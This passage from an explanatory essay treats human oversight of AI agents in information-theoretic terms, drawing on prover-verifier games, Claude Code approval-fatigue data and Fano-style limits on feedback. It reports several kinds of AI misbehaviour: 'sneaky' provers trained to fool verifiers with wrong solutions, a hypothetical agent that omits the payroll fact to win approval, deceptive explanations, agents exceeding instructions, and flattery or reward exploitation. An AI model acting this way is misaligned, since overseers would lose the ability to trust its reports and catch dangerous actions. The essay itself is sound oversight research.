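m₁ − m₂ = 2s + e₁ − e₂

Suppose n has a standard deviation of 3 and each e has a standard deviation of 1. The best possible reader then misjudges 38% of answers with the first argument alone and 8% with both. The second argument helps because the reader can compare it with the first, though on its own it would be no better than the first.

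The actual improvement was far smaller, from 58.3% correct verdicts to 60.4%. The comparison works only if the model's arguments against right answers are weaker than its arguments against wrong ones, and the reader notices the difference. In one example from the paper, the argument against a correctly solved integral lists errors that somebody could make, such as forgetting a factor of one half, but identifies none in the solution. A reader who knows calculus can see that this argument is weak, but a reader who doesn't may mistake it for a real objection.

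The extra argument also takes time to read. Reading 500 words at 233 words per minute takes over two minutes, so this method would not suit an engineer who has 30 seconds per request.

Earlier experiments on debate between AI models or people also gave mixed results. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites one in which debate did not help people answer hard reading questions in limited time. In another, human judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser who argued for the right answer half the time and for a wrong one otherwise.

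### Training a model to write for a weaker checker

Kirchner and colleagues, then at OpenAI, tried to make the first argument easier to check instead of adding a second one. They first trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school maths problems, rewarding it only for correct final answers. The model became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and later became largely unintelligible.

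The researchers then gave people 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. In the main study, 75 paid participants gave 15,983 verdicts. Someone reading at 233 words per minute can read about 175 words in 45 seconds, and the instructions said that participants might not have time to read everything. Optimisation had improved the model's answers, but according to OpenAI, people made nearly twice as many errors when judging the highly optimised solutions as they did with less optimised ones. They also took longer to reach a correct verdict.

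The remedy was a game between two models, a prover that writes solutions and a much smaller verifier that scores how likely each solution is to be right. Ideally, the game would lead to two properties:

- Completeness: the prover's solutions are right, and the verifier accepts them.
- Soundness: the verifier rejects every wrong solution, even one written to deceive it.

If both held perfectly, the verifier's verdict would carry all the decision information. In practice, Kirchner and colleagues aimed for an approximation and trained the models in rounds. In each round, the verifier first learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. The prover then trained in two roles, earning reward for convincing the verifier with right solutions in the "helpful" role and with wrong ones in the "sneaky" role. The next round's verifier learned from the new solutions of both kinds.

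Over successive rounds of training, people judged the helpful solutions more accurately and more quickly. By the end, those solutions were as easy to judge as the ones the model wrote before this training, and they were right much more often. But they were right less often than solutions from the model trained only for correctness. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the figures as 60% and 80%. This loss of accuracy is usually called the "legibility tax".

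Training against a small model also helped people, which was not obvious in advance. One explanation is that both are limited readers, so a solution that makes the needed information easy for one to extract often does the same for the other. The results depended on the size of the verifier. One with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power worked well. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and some solutions turned to gibberish. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool, and the solutions were hard for people to judge. In terms of usable information, training fitted the prover's solutions to a particular family of readers, and only some families resembled people.

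The sneaky solutions show how little text an error can take up. In one, two people are buying paint for 1,150 square feet of wall, and a gallon covers 400. The solution is about 250 words long and sensible throughout, except that it gives 1,150 divided by 400 as 3.25 when the answer is about 2.9. It therefore concludes that the buyers need four gallons instead of three, and that each pays $100 instead of $75. A summary could keep nearly every sentence and still omit the number a checker needs. In a pilot study with ten people, accuracy on sneaky solutions fell as training went on, though Kirchner and colleagues warn that fatigue or practice may have affected the results.

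Kirchner and colleagues note that legibility, in their sense, concerns whether a reader can verify a solution, however the model arrived at it. A solution can therefore be easy to check without faithfully showing how the model reached it. Checking the solution may be enough for a sum, but an overseer who wants to know why an agent proposed a deletion also needs a faithful account.

### Separating the solution from its explanation

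Kirchner and colleagues suspected that the tax came partly from the model using the same text to work out the answer and to justify it. They proposed training a second model to translate the working into a readable proof. Kim and Lee did this with small open models. A solver trained only for correctness was right on 57.0% of test problems, and the translated solutions were right on 56.9%. Their version of the original game reached only 22.3%. The comparison probably overstates the benefit, because the prover in that version had no room to reason before writing its proof, as Kim and Lee acknowledge. They did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

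Other work suggests that better models do not automatically produce readable reasoning. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) gave weaker models incomplete traces from 12 reasoning models and measured how well the weaker models could finish the tasks. Across 84,000 traces, those from the most accurate and the most efficient models were the least useful. Efficient traces are short and can omit steps that a weaker reader needs. The measure also predicted how well weak models could check traces for maths and logic problems, but it was less reliable for traces that depended on facts.

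Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, studied how faithful and informative reasoning traces become when models train on problems with checkable answers. Some earlier research found that traces improve early in such training without any special effort. Xiong and colleagues found that this improvement depends heavily on the training data, and that better reasoning does not imply a more transparent trace.

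### Writers with goals of their own

In rate-distortion theory, a cooperative encoder drops the bits whose loss adds the least distortion. An AI system writing an explanation also has to leave out most of what it could say, but its training determines what it leaves out, and the reader sees only what remains.

Suppose the agent on the file server knows ten facts about a proposed deletion, and the engineer has time to read five. Nine of the facts are reassuring, and the tenth is that one folder holds the only copy of the payroll records. An agent trained to produce correct verdicts would report the tenth fact first, because it decides the matter, while one trained to win approval would leave it out and report five of the reassuring facts. Both accounts are true and equally long, and the engineer can't tell from the text which kind of agent wrote it.

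An agent that cares only about approval would write the same reassuring account for every action. Even a 300-word account would then give the overseer no help in deciding whether to approve the action. An employer can limit the agent's choice of what to report by requiring certain facts every time, such as whether a backup exists, but only if somebody knows beforehand which facts matter.

Kirchner and colleagues tested a writer of this kind by rewarding the prover for convincing the verifier, whether or not its solutions were right. When the verifier was small enough, the prover learned to write convincing solutions, fewer than one in five of which were correct. Retraining the verifier on these solutions generally made it harder to fool, but in the pilot study people judged later solutions no better than earlier ones. Training a model on human approval can also lead people to accept more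 of its wrong answers.

Explanations can also do harm when they are meant to deceive. The MIT Media Lab describes an experiment in which nearly 600 people judged whether news headlines were true, then received feedback from either an accurate or a deceptive AI system. Some saw only the label "true" or "false", and others also saw an explanation. The lab reports that deceptive reasoning amplified misinformation.

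Even a faithful translator can end up in this position. In Kim and Lee's method, the translator must keep the solver's answer and argue for it as convincingly as possible. The solver was wrong on 43% of test problems, and when it is wrong, their proof treats a faithful translation as another attempt to trick the verifier. The verifier's defence is its training on thousands of problems with known answers. Human overseers seldom get such training, and the people in Kirchner and colleagues' main study never learned whether their verdicts were right.

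## Approving an AI agent's commands one at a time

Many overseers judge single actions, with even less explanation than the readers in those experiments had. Before a coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code runs a command or changes a file, it can show the developer the proposed action and wait for approval. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found this kind of approval in 15 of the 21 working agent systems they analysed. They note that one request to reorganise some login code can trigger dozens of approval prompts.

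Developers who answer that many prompts may stop paying close attention to what they approve, a problem known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a large test of how well people review such prompts. The company published it on 7 August to explain why an automated check would replace the prompts by default on most of its plans.

### One dangerous command per session

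Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it did no damage.

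The testers blocked the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which gives the full table:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Of the 116 commands that the check missed, the testers caught 6, or about 5%. Adding a tester as a second reviewer would have raised the number of blocked commands only from 937 to 943. The commands that got past the check were harder than average for people, so the two reviewers' mistakes were not independent, although the model by Varshney and colleagues assumes they are.

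Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The decline fits approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Testers who reached their fiftieth prompt may have been less careful from the start, and Anthropic does not report whether the timing of the dangerous command was random.

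Fatigue within a session also explains only a small part of the result. If the testers had kept up their early rate of 17% throughout, they would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143 and still missed 874. They may already have had a habit of approving when they started, or they may not have understood the commands.

According to Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the automated check receives only what the user wrote and the actions the agent took. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that they can't lead the check to allow something it should block. When the team put those explanations and the output of the agent's tools back in, the check did worse on a set of real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions.

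### How many bits a verdict carries

These figures allow a rough estimate of the decision information in each verdict. Suppose that 1 prompt in 100 is dangerous, and that a person rejects 13.6% of dangerous commands and 3% of safe ones. The person then rejects 3.1% of all prompts, and

I(A; V) = H(A) − H(A|V)
= H(0.031) − [0.01 × H(0.136) + 0.99 × H(0.03)]
≈ 0.1997 − 0.1982
= 0.0015 bits

A perfect verdict would carry 0.081 bits, so the person supplies less than 2% of the information needed for the decision. The chance that a command is dangerous is 1% before the person answers and still 0.89% after they approve it.

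This calculation is only an illustration. The catch rate comes from the paid testers, the 3% is the share of all permission prompts that ordinary users reject, and the base rate is an assumption. Anthropic does not report how often the testers rejected safe commands, which strongly affects the result. If they never did, each verdict would carry 0.0092 bits, or 11% of the maximum. If they rejected safe commands as often as dangerous ones, 13.6% of the time, the verdicts would carry no information. The base rate has less effect on the percentage. With the 3% figure and 1 dangerous prompt in 1,000, each verdict would carry about 1.3% of the maximum.

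The same calculation for the automated check requires its false alarm rate, which the earlier post reports as 0.4% on 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees. The last column uses the losses from the file server example, 100 for a missed danger and 1 for a false alarm.

| Reviewer | Dangerous commands blocked | Safe commands blocked | Bits per verdict | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 0 | 1.00 |
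| Person | 13.6% | 3% | 0.0015 | 0.89 |
| Automated check | 89% | 0.4% | 0.057 | 0.11 |
| Perfect reviewer | 100% | 0% | 0.081 | 0 |

By this estimate, the person is much closer to the zero-bit policy of approving everything than to the automated check. The check's row may overstate its performance, because the version in the earlier post missed 17% of 52 real cases of an agent exceeding its instructions. That miss rate would reduce the information in its verdicts to about 0.052 bits and raise the loss to 0.17. In most of the misses the team examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to.

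### Whether the testers behaved like real overseers

The testers were paid to complete a session in a test environment and had nothing of their own at risk, so they might have read less carefully than a developer whose company's database is at stake. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, people used more information when they were paid more, so the 13.6% could be well below what the same testers would achieve at work.

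Anthropic had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. Among these sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. However, users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have had different tasks. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so the comparison could mislead in either direction if the systems flag the two modes differently.

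Anthropic is also reporting on its own product, and it has a commercial interest in agents that work for hours without interruption. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about the announcement, the programmer Willison (2026) accepted that asking people to click "OK" every few steps would not keep them safe. He noted that the check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about resisting malicious instructions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

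The experiment's main weakness as evidence of how much explanation a person can absorb is that it did not vary the explanation. Every tester saw the usual kind of permission prompt. The result shows that people extract very little from such prompts, but not whether a longer, shorter or clearer one would have helped.

### Why people reject more plans than commands

In ordinary use, people reject 3% of Claude Code's permission prompts but 39% of the plans it presents for approval. One interpretation is that people think carefully about a few large decisions but approve many small ones with little thought. If so, an employer could make better use of an overseer's attention by asking for fewer decisions.

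The rejection rates alone cannot establish this. If 1% of commands are dangerous, a perfect overseer rejects only that 1%, so a very careful overseer could in principle have a 3% rejection rate. The rates do limit how much information a verdict can carry. The limit is the verdict's entropy, which is 0.19 bits for a command and 0.96 bits for a plan. How much of that people use depends on whether they reject the right plans, which nobody has measured.

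People may also reject plans for reasons that have little to do with danger. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them at one large technology company. The developers described planning as a negotiation in which they questioned the agent's choices, such as why it had proposed two classes, and refined the plan over several rounds. Rejecting a plan in such a negotiation can simply be a way to request a change to one step. It also wastes little work, because the agent has not started to carry out the plan.

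Unlike a plan, which explains its purpose in words, a command often doesn't show what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 31 of them, the user had approved a prompt that showed the command but not its effect on the files. A prompt to run a setup script looks routine, for example, but the user is approving whatever the script contains. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session.

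Reviewing a plan carefully does not check the commands that carry it out. Many of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treated the plan as a reliable guide to what the agent had done, and they rarely watched it work. On the file server, an engineer could rightly approve a plan to remove old temporary files and never see that the command also covers the payroll folder. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found a similar gap between how they reviewed code and how they reviewed commands. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that was not statistically significant.

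### Testing fewer decisions

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) directly tests whether people block more actions when they answer fewer prompts. In the experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for.

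One group approved or denied all 18 actions and blocked 59.6% of the seven bad ones. For a second group, a model let eight harmless actions through and asked about the other ten, including all seven bad ones. This group blocked 53.9%, so removing nearly half of the prompts did not make people stricter. A third group first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, and chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. They then answered about 11 prompts each and blocked only 40% of the bad actions, mostly because they said yes when the assistant asked.

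The first group did far better than Anthropic's testers. Its verdicts carried about 0.26 bits each out of a possible 0.96, assuming that all bad actions were equally easy to spot. But 39% of the actions were bad, the prompts described them in everyday language, and 18 prompts may be too few to tire anybody. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how well somebody would do after answering 50 prompts, with no reason to expect trouble.

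Reducing the number of decisions can also go too far. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) had 48 people monitor agents and repair the agents' mistakes. Their model scheduled confirmations partway through each task by weighing the time a check takes against the time needed to redo work after an error. This cut completion time by 13.5% compared with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred the mid-task checks. However, the checks were timed to save time, not to catch dangerous actions.

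A simulation by Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, also favours a middle course. It assumes that a reviewer catches every risky action up to a capacity of C reviews and then becomes less reliable. After ℓ reviews, the chance of catching a risky action is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

With C = 25, reliability therefore falls to 50% after 50 reviews and to its minimum of 20% after 65. Turan applied this curve to 125 agent actions, many of them deliberately hard to judge. Sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of the risky ones through. Sending only the 64% that an automated guard rated most risky reduced this to 42%, because the reviewer was less tired when judging them.

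Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumed curve. Anthropic's testers started far below 100%. If the difference between 17% and 5% is entirely due to fatigue, preventing it would recover only 12 percentage points. For reviewers like these, sending fewer prompts would help less than finding out why they miss so much at the start.

### Changing what the prompt shows

Those early misses may have occurred because the prompt lacks the facts needed for a verdict. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient and the file name both look fine, and nobody could tell from the request alone that the file contains the raw invoices.

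Hossain and colleagues showed each of 80 volunteers one of four kinds of prompt, with 20 volunteers per kind. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. The simplest prompt gave a short description. The second added the exact details of the action, and the third added the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third, but linked the relevant events and stated their combined effect in one place, without labeling the action a violation. The bits in the last column are estimated from the approval rates, and a perfect verdict would carry one bit.

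| Prompt | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time | Bits per verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 0.13 |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 0.19 |
| Instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 0.24 |
| Same facts, combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 0.30 |

More explanation led to better verdicts here, unlike in most of the experiments with long answers from language models. The added text contained facts that the reader could not have worked out from the request, whereas an explanation of a maths answer adds only steps. But people took longer to reach these better verdicts. The first two prompts both yielded about 0.008 bits per second, and the full log yielded 0.006. Stating the combined effect raised the rate to 0.009, because readers no longer had to work out the chain of events themselves.

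The advantage of the fourth prompt over the log is uncertain. After adjustment, it reduced approvals of bad requests by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. For violations that depended on several linked steps, people approved 7 of 30 with either prompt. Volunteers who see a bad request half the time are also probably more suspicious than a developer who rarely sees one.

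A clearer display does not always improve overseers' judgments. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that showed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change.

### Designing for the overseer

Anthropic responded to approval fatigue by having a machine make most of the approval decisions. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that developers should instead redesign agents around what overseers need. In their view, "oversight degrades the overseer", because supervising an agent wears down the skills that supervision requires. People who hand work to a machine get less practice at it, so they become worse at noticing when the machine is wrong. The argument goes back to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who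 in 1983 called this an irony of automation.

Mitchell and colleagues also warn that the problem could reinforce itself, though they have not measured this effect. If a developer trains an agent on users' approvals, a tired user who approves whatever reads smoothly teaches the agent to write smooth, oversimplified summaries, which would make the next user's review even weaker.

They propose changes to both the software and the workplace. An agent could finish a logical unit of work and show all the changes together, or require explicit verification before a consequential step. It could also ask users to record their own view before showing its recommendation. Employers could enforce breaks, rotate people between tasks, have them regularly do the work without AI, and stop rewarding them for speed. Ending rewards for speed fits the finding by Liu and colleagues that people use less information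 when there is no pause between trials.

Mitchell and colleagues accept that better explanations and logs are necessary but reject the objection that these would be enough on their own. They argue that an explanation works only if the reader still has the skill and attention to use it, and that a wrong explanation can anchor the reader's judgement. No display can relieve the exhaustion of a long session. They also reject the objection that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary, arguing that nobody has demonstrated such reliability and that laws and safety frameworks require oversight now.

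Most of the proposals come from research on other kinds of automation, and the paper does not test them on people supervising agents. Based on the experiments above, stating the combined effect of several steps seems to help, and so do checks in the middle of a task. Letting users set limits in advance did not help in Yan's experiment, because people mostly told the assistant to ask them. Breaks may restore some attention, but a lack of breaks cannot account for the 83% of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers missed early on.

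Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors among an agent's requests to see whether the overseer catches them. Anthropic did something similar once with each tester, and an employer could do it continuously with people who have real work at stake. But if one person's true catch rate is 13.6%, estimating it to within five percentage points takes about 180 planted errors. At one planted error per 100 prompts, the overseer would have to answer 18,000 prompts. Planting errors more often would produce an estimate sooner, but the overseer might start to expect them and read more carefully than usual.

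## A lower limit on error when human feedback carries few bits

A developer can also train an AI system on people's verdicts so that it learns what they want. If each verdict carries few bits, the system may get too little information to learn from. In *The Alignment Bottleneck*, Cao (2025) derives a lower limit on the resulting error. The limit is a theorem about an idealised channel, and the paper contains no experiments.

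Cao models feedback as a chain:

U → H → Y

U is the target (what the person wants), H is the judgement the person forms about it, and Y is the feedback the person gives, such as a rating or a choice between two answers. (H followed by brackets still means entropy.) Information can be lost in the link from U to H or in the link from H to Y. An engineer may have a detailed view of a proposed deletion but only an "approve" button to express it, or a large comment box but only a vague view. By the data-processing inequality, the feedback can carry no more information about the target than the narrower link allows. This maximum is the capacity C, which Cao averages over the public context, which is what both sides can see, such as a directory listing. Cao expects the link from target to judgement to be the narrower one in most cases.

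### Deriving the limit

The proof starts with a list of M possible targets, each paired with an action that suits it. (M stood for the explanation in earlier formulas, but here it is a number.) Losses run from 0 to 1. The action paired with the true target has a loss of at most ε, and an action paired with any other target has a loss of at least ε + Δ, so confusing two targets adds at least Δ to the loss.

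One target, J, comes up at random, with all M equally likely. The learner sees the feedback and acts, and Ĵ is the target that its action suits. If P is the probability that Ĵ differs from J, the average loss, or risk, satisfies

risk ≥ (ε + Δ) × P

Fano's inequality gives a lower limit on P. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, explain it through two questions that would reveal J to somebody who knows Ĵ. One asks whether Ĵ is right, and its answer has an entropy of H(P). If Ĵ is wrong, the other asks which of the remaining M − 1 targets is the true one, and its answer has an entropy of at most log(M − 1). Therefore

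H(J|Ĵ) ≤ H(P) + P log(M − 1)

The left side equals log M − I(J; Ĵ), because J has an entropy of log M before any feedback arrives. On the right, H(P) is at most log 2, and log(M − 1) is less than log M. With these simplifications,

log M − I(J; Ĵ) ≤ log 2 + P log M

P ≥ 1 − (I(J; Ĵ) + log 2) / log M

The learner finds out about J only through the feedback, so I(J; Ĵ) is at most C. Putting C in its place and multiplying by the cost of a mistake gives Cao's limit:

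risk ≥ (ε + Δ) (1 − (C + log 2) / log M)

Cao uses natural logarithms, but if C is measured in bits and logarithms are base 2, log 2 is 1. If the right side is negative, the limit is zero and the formula does not constrain the error.

### Ten preferences and four bits

Suppose ten yes-or-no preferences describe how an employer wants the agent to clean up the file server, such as whether to keep old logs and whether to keep drafts. They allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 policies. The agent has to get all ten preferences right, so ε = 0 and Δ = 1. If the employer's feedback carries 4 bits,

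risk ≥ 1 − (4 + 1) / 10 = 0.5

The agent therefore chooses a wrong policy at least half the time, whatever learning method it uses. The table shows how Cao's limit changes with the capacity and the number of targets.

| Capacity | 32 targets | 1,024 targets | About a million targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 bits | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| 2 bits | 40% | 70% | 85% |
| 4 bits | 0% | 50% | 75% |
| 8 bits | 0% | 10% | 55% |
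| 12 bits | 0% | 0% | 35% |

An error rate of 10% requires at least 8 bits with 1,024 targets and at least 17 with a million. Cao infers that a system meant to serve people with many different values needs a capacity that grows with log M. However, Cao defines capacity for a particular set of targets, so a value of C measured for one column of the table may not hold for the next.

The real error can be far above the limit. Four clear yes-or-no answers carry 4 bits and settle four of the ten preferences. That leaves 64 possible policies, so the agent is wrong 98.4% of the time. The error reaches the 50% limit with a more unusual kind of feedback, in which the employer names the exact policy half the time and a random wrong one otherwise. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) proves that a channel of this type meets the full version of Fano's inequality exactly. Both kinds of feedback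 carry about 4 bits, so capacity alone doesn't determine the error.

The limit also depends on the choice of loss. If the loss is the share of the ten preferences that the agent gets wrong, confusing two policies can produce a loss as small as 0.1, and Cao's limit falls to 5%. The rate-distortion function gives a stronger limit. Describing ten independent preferences with a share D of them wrong takes at least 10 × (1 − H(D)) bits, so with 4 bits the agent must get at least 14.6% wrong. Using the 4 bits to learn four preferences exactly and guessing the other six would leave 30% wrong on average. Rodriguez Dominguez (2026) uses the rate-distortion approach in *Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck*, setting the minimum error at the distortion for which R(D) equals the information in human supervision.

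The example also assumes that all 1,024 policies are equally likely before any feedback, but training on a great deal of human writing already gives a model evidence that most employers want to keep payroll records. If that evidence cut the initial uncertainty from ten bits to five, with all 1,024 policies still possible, the full version of Fano's inequality would give a minimum error of only about 6.5% for 4 bits of feedback.

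Nayebi's *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment* proves a related lower limit on how much people and AI systems must communicate to reach approximate agreement on a set of objectives. Once there are enough objectives or participants, no amount of computing power removes the need for this communication. In the comments on *From barriers to alignment to the first formal corrigibility*, a post about this work, one commenter suggested that after pretraining on text, people would only need to send the model a short pointer to what they want. The reply was that a pointer is an index into a large set of possibilities, so somebody has to supply the bits at some stage. A further comment put the training text at about 10¹⁵ bits and noted that some bits are much easier to obtain than others. That seems the more important point for Cao's limit, which concerns only the bits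 that human feedback has to supply.

### The upper limit

Cao pairs the lower limit with an upper one from PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds how much worse a trained model does on new cases than on its training data. The upper limit is the training error plus a penalty, which grows with the distance that training moves the model from a starting guess fixed in advance and shrinks as the number of labels grows. Cao shows that capacity restricts this distance too, because each label can carry at most C bits about its target. Further terms cover the public context, the starting guess and any noise that the model memorises.

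The range between the lower and upper limits can be too wide to use. The distance that capacity allows grows in proportion to the number of labels, which cancels the benefit of having more of them and leaves a penalty of at least √(C/2), with C in natural units (one bit is 0.69). For 4 bits the penalty is 1.18, although the loss can never exceed 1. The upper limit also covers the true risk only if the training data come from the same set of targets and the training loss reflects what people want given their feedback, which the learner may have no way to calculate.

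Cao suggests that once a model has extracted all the useful signal from human feedback, further training fits the quirks of that feedback, and that this could help explain why models flatter users or exploit flaws in their rewards. The explanation is plausible, but the theorem doesn't show that it is the main cause.

### Asking more than once

Cao concludes that more labels alone cannot overcome the lower limit. This is correct under Cao's assumptions that the learner sees one piece of feedback per target and that every new label in the training set concerns a new, independently drawn target. Labels from a thousand other employers might teach the agent how to interpret feedback, but they contain no information about what this employer wants. The formula therefore has no term for the number of labels.

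In practice, people can often answer several questions about the same target. If the answers are independent of one another once the target is fixed, Scarlett and Cevher show that together they carry at most the sum of what each carries alone. For n answers, the limit becomes

P ≥ 1 − (nC + log 2) / log M

In the example, a second 4-bit answer lowers the minimum error from 50% to 10%, and a third reduces it to zero. Ten yes-or-no answers, one for each preference, also identify the policy with certainty. The claim about labels is therefore false for repeated feedback of this kind.

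The sum is only a maximum, and an employer who always answers the same question in the same way adds no information after the first answer. Repeated noisy answers add some information, but less than the maximum. Suppose the employer names the right policy half the time and otherwise picks a wrong one at random, independently each time. The agent's best guess is wrong about 50% of the time after one or two answers, 38% after three, 16% after five and 1% after ten. *Exact Exponent in Optimal Rates for Crowdsourcing* (2016) shows more generally that when several workers label the same item, the number of workers needed grows with the logarithm of one over the error rate, so reducing the error rate from 1% to 0.01% takes roughly twice as many.

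Whether repetition helps also depends on which link in Cao's chain has low capacity. If an employer forms one judgement and then answers many questions about it, all the answers together can carry no more information about the target than that judgement does. If the judgement carries 8 bits and each answer 4, a second answer can lower the minimum error to 10%, but a hundred more cannot lower it further unless the employer thinks again or looks at new evidence. A version of Cao's claim therefore still holds for repeated labels, with the capacity of the first link in place of C.

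Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, derives a limit of the same form in which information about one target adds up over labels. The model describes a person choosing between two answers:

log-odds of choosing the first = η + β × (difference in value)

Here β is how much attention the person gives to the difference, and η is a default tendency, such as a preference for whichever answer looks more familiar. When attention is low, the information in a label falls with the square of β, so halving β requires about four times as many labels. If β times the difference is 0.1, identifying the better answer with at most a 5% chance of error takes at least 324 labels. If β is zero, no number of labels is enough. From an even split of votes alone, we can't tell whether two answers are equally good or people missed a large difference.

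Uneven attention can mislead a learner even with unlimited data. In Xing's example, answers A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0, and people give ten times as much attention to comparing B with C as to comparing A with C. The majority prefers the better answer in every pair. But the Bradley–Terry model, the standard way to turn choices into scores, ranks B above A. A learner that counted majorities would get the order right, so the error comes from the fitting method rather than a shortage of bits. Both methods would get the order wrong if a default tendency were strong enough to reverse a majority.

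Rodriguez Dominguez points out that if two different correct answers always draw the same label, no number of labels will separate them, but outside information, such as the result of running a program or looking up a fact, might. In a test on school maths problems, a score based only on human-side supervision picked the correct one of two solutions 69.6% of the time. Mixing that score equally with an automatic check of the final answer raised the rate to 98.3%. The improvement is unsurprising because the check used the known correct answers, and an overseer seldom has anything so reliable.

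### From feedback to oversight

Cao's channel runs from a person to a machine. In oversight, an explanation runs from the machine to a person, who returns a verdict:

correct verdict → explanation → reader's judgement → verdict

The data-processing step still applies after this change, so the verdict cannot contain more decision information than the narrowest link carries, whether or not the agent writes honestly. If the engineer also inspects the server, the limit has to include that evidence, because the explanation is no longer the only source of information. *The Query Channel* (2026) applies a capacity limit to an even earlier link, where an explanation method learns about a model by masking parts of its input.

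Fano's inequality also survives, but Cao's simplified version does not. With only "approve" and "reject", log₂ M is 1 and the formula gives −C, which is no limit at all. Scarlett and Cevher recommend the full inequality for two outcomes. Once the reader knows that a verdict is wrong, only one alternative remains, so the second question disappears:

H(P) ≥ H(V) − I(A; V)

This is the same relation as Krishnamachari's formula for the rate-distortion function. With the clearest prompt in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, each verdict carried about 0.30 bits out of a possible one. At that rate, the inequality requires at least 19.0% of verdicts to be wrong, and 19.2% were wrong in the experiment.

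The lower limit is much further from the actual error when danger is rare. The earlier estimate based on Anthropic's testers gave 0.0015 bits per verdict, with 1 prompt in 100 dangerous. The minimum error is then 0.98%, but the person in that estimate is wrong 3.8% of the time. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* explains that the inequality is loose when some answers are much less reliable than others. Here about 1% of approvals are wrong, compared with 96% of rejections.

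Cao's treatment of loss also suits oversight poorly, because ε + Δ can be no larger than the smallest loss from any mistake. If a missed danger has a loss of 1 and a false alarm has a loss of 0.01, the lower limit on risk shrinks a hundredfold, even if every mistake is a missed danger. The rate-distortion function can use the two losses directly.

An overseer who must correct an action, not just reject it, chooses from many more possibilities. Suppose the engineer must name the one folder out of 1,024 that the agent should leave alone, with all folders equally likely. If only 4 bits about the right folder get through, Cao's original limit applies, so at least half of the corrections will be wrong.

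The assumption of one answer per target suits oversight better than training, since every proposed action has its own correct verdict. *Epistemic Throughput* (2026) shows for a simple model that when items carry independent claims like these, using scarce attention well means choosing which items to verify. A second engineer can still help by noticing a different part of the same explanation. But *Odds Law* (2026) proves that no series of checkers working from the same evidence can beat the best decision from that evidence, so extra readers cannot restore a fact that the explanation omits. The PAC-Bayes limit describes a model trained on many labels, so it does not apply to an engineer who reads one explanation and decides.

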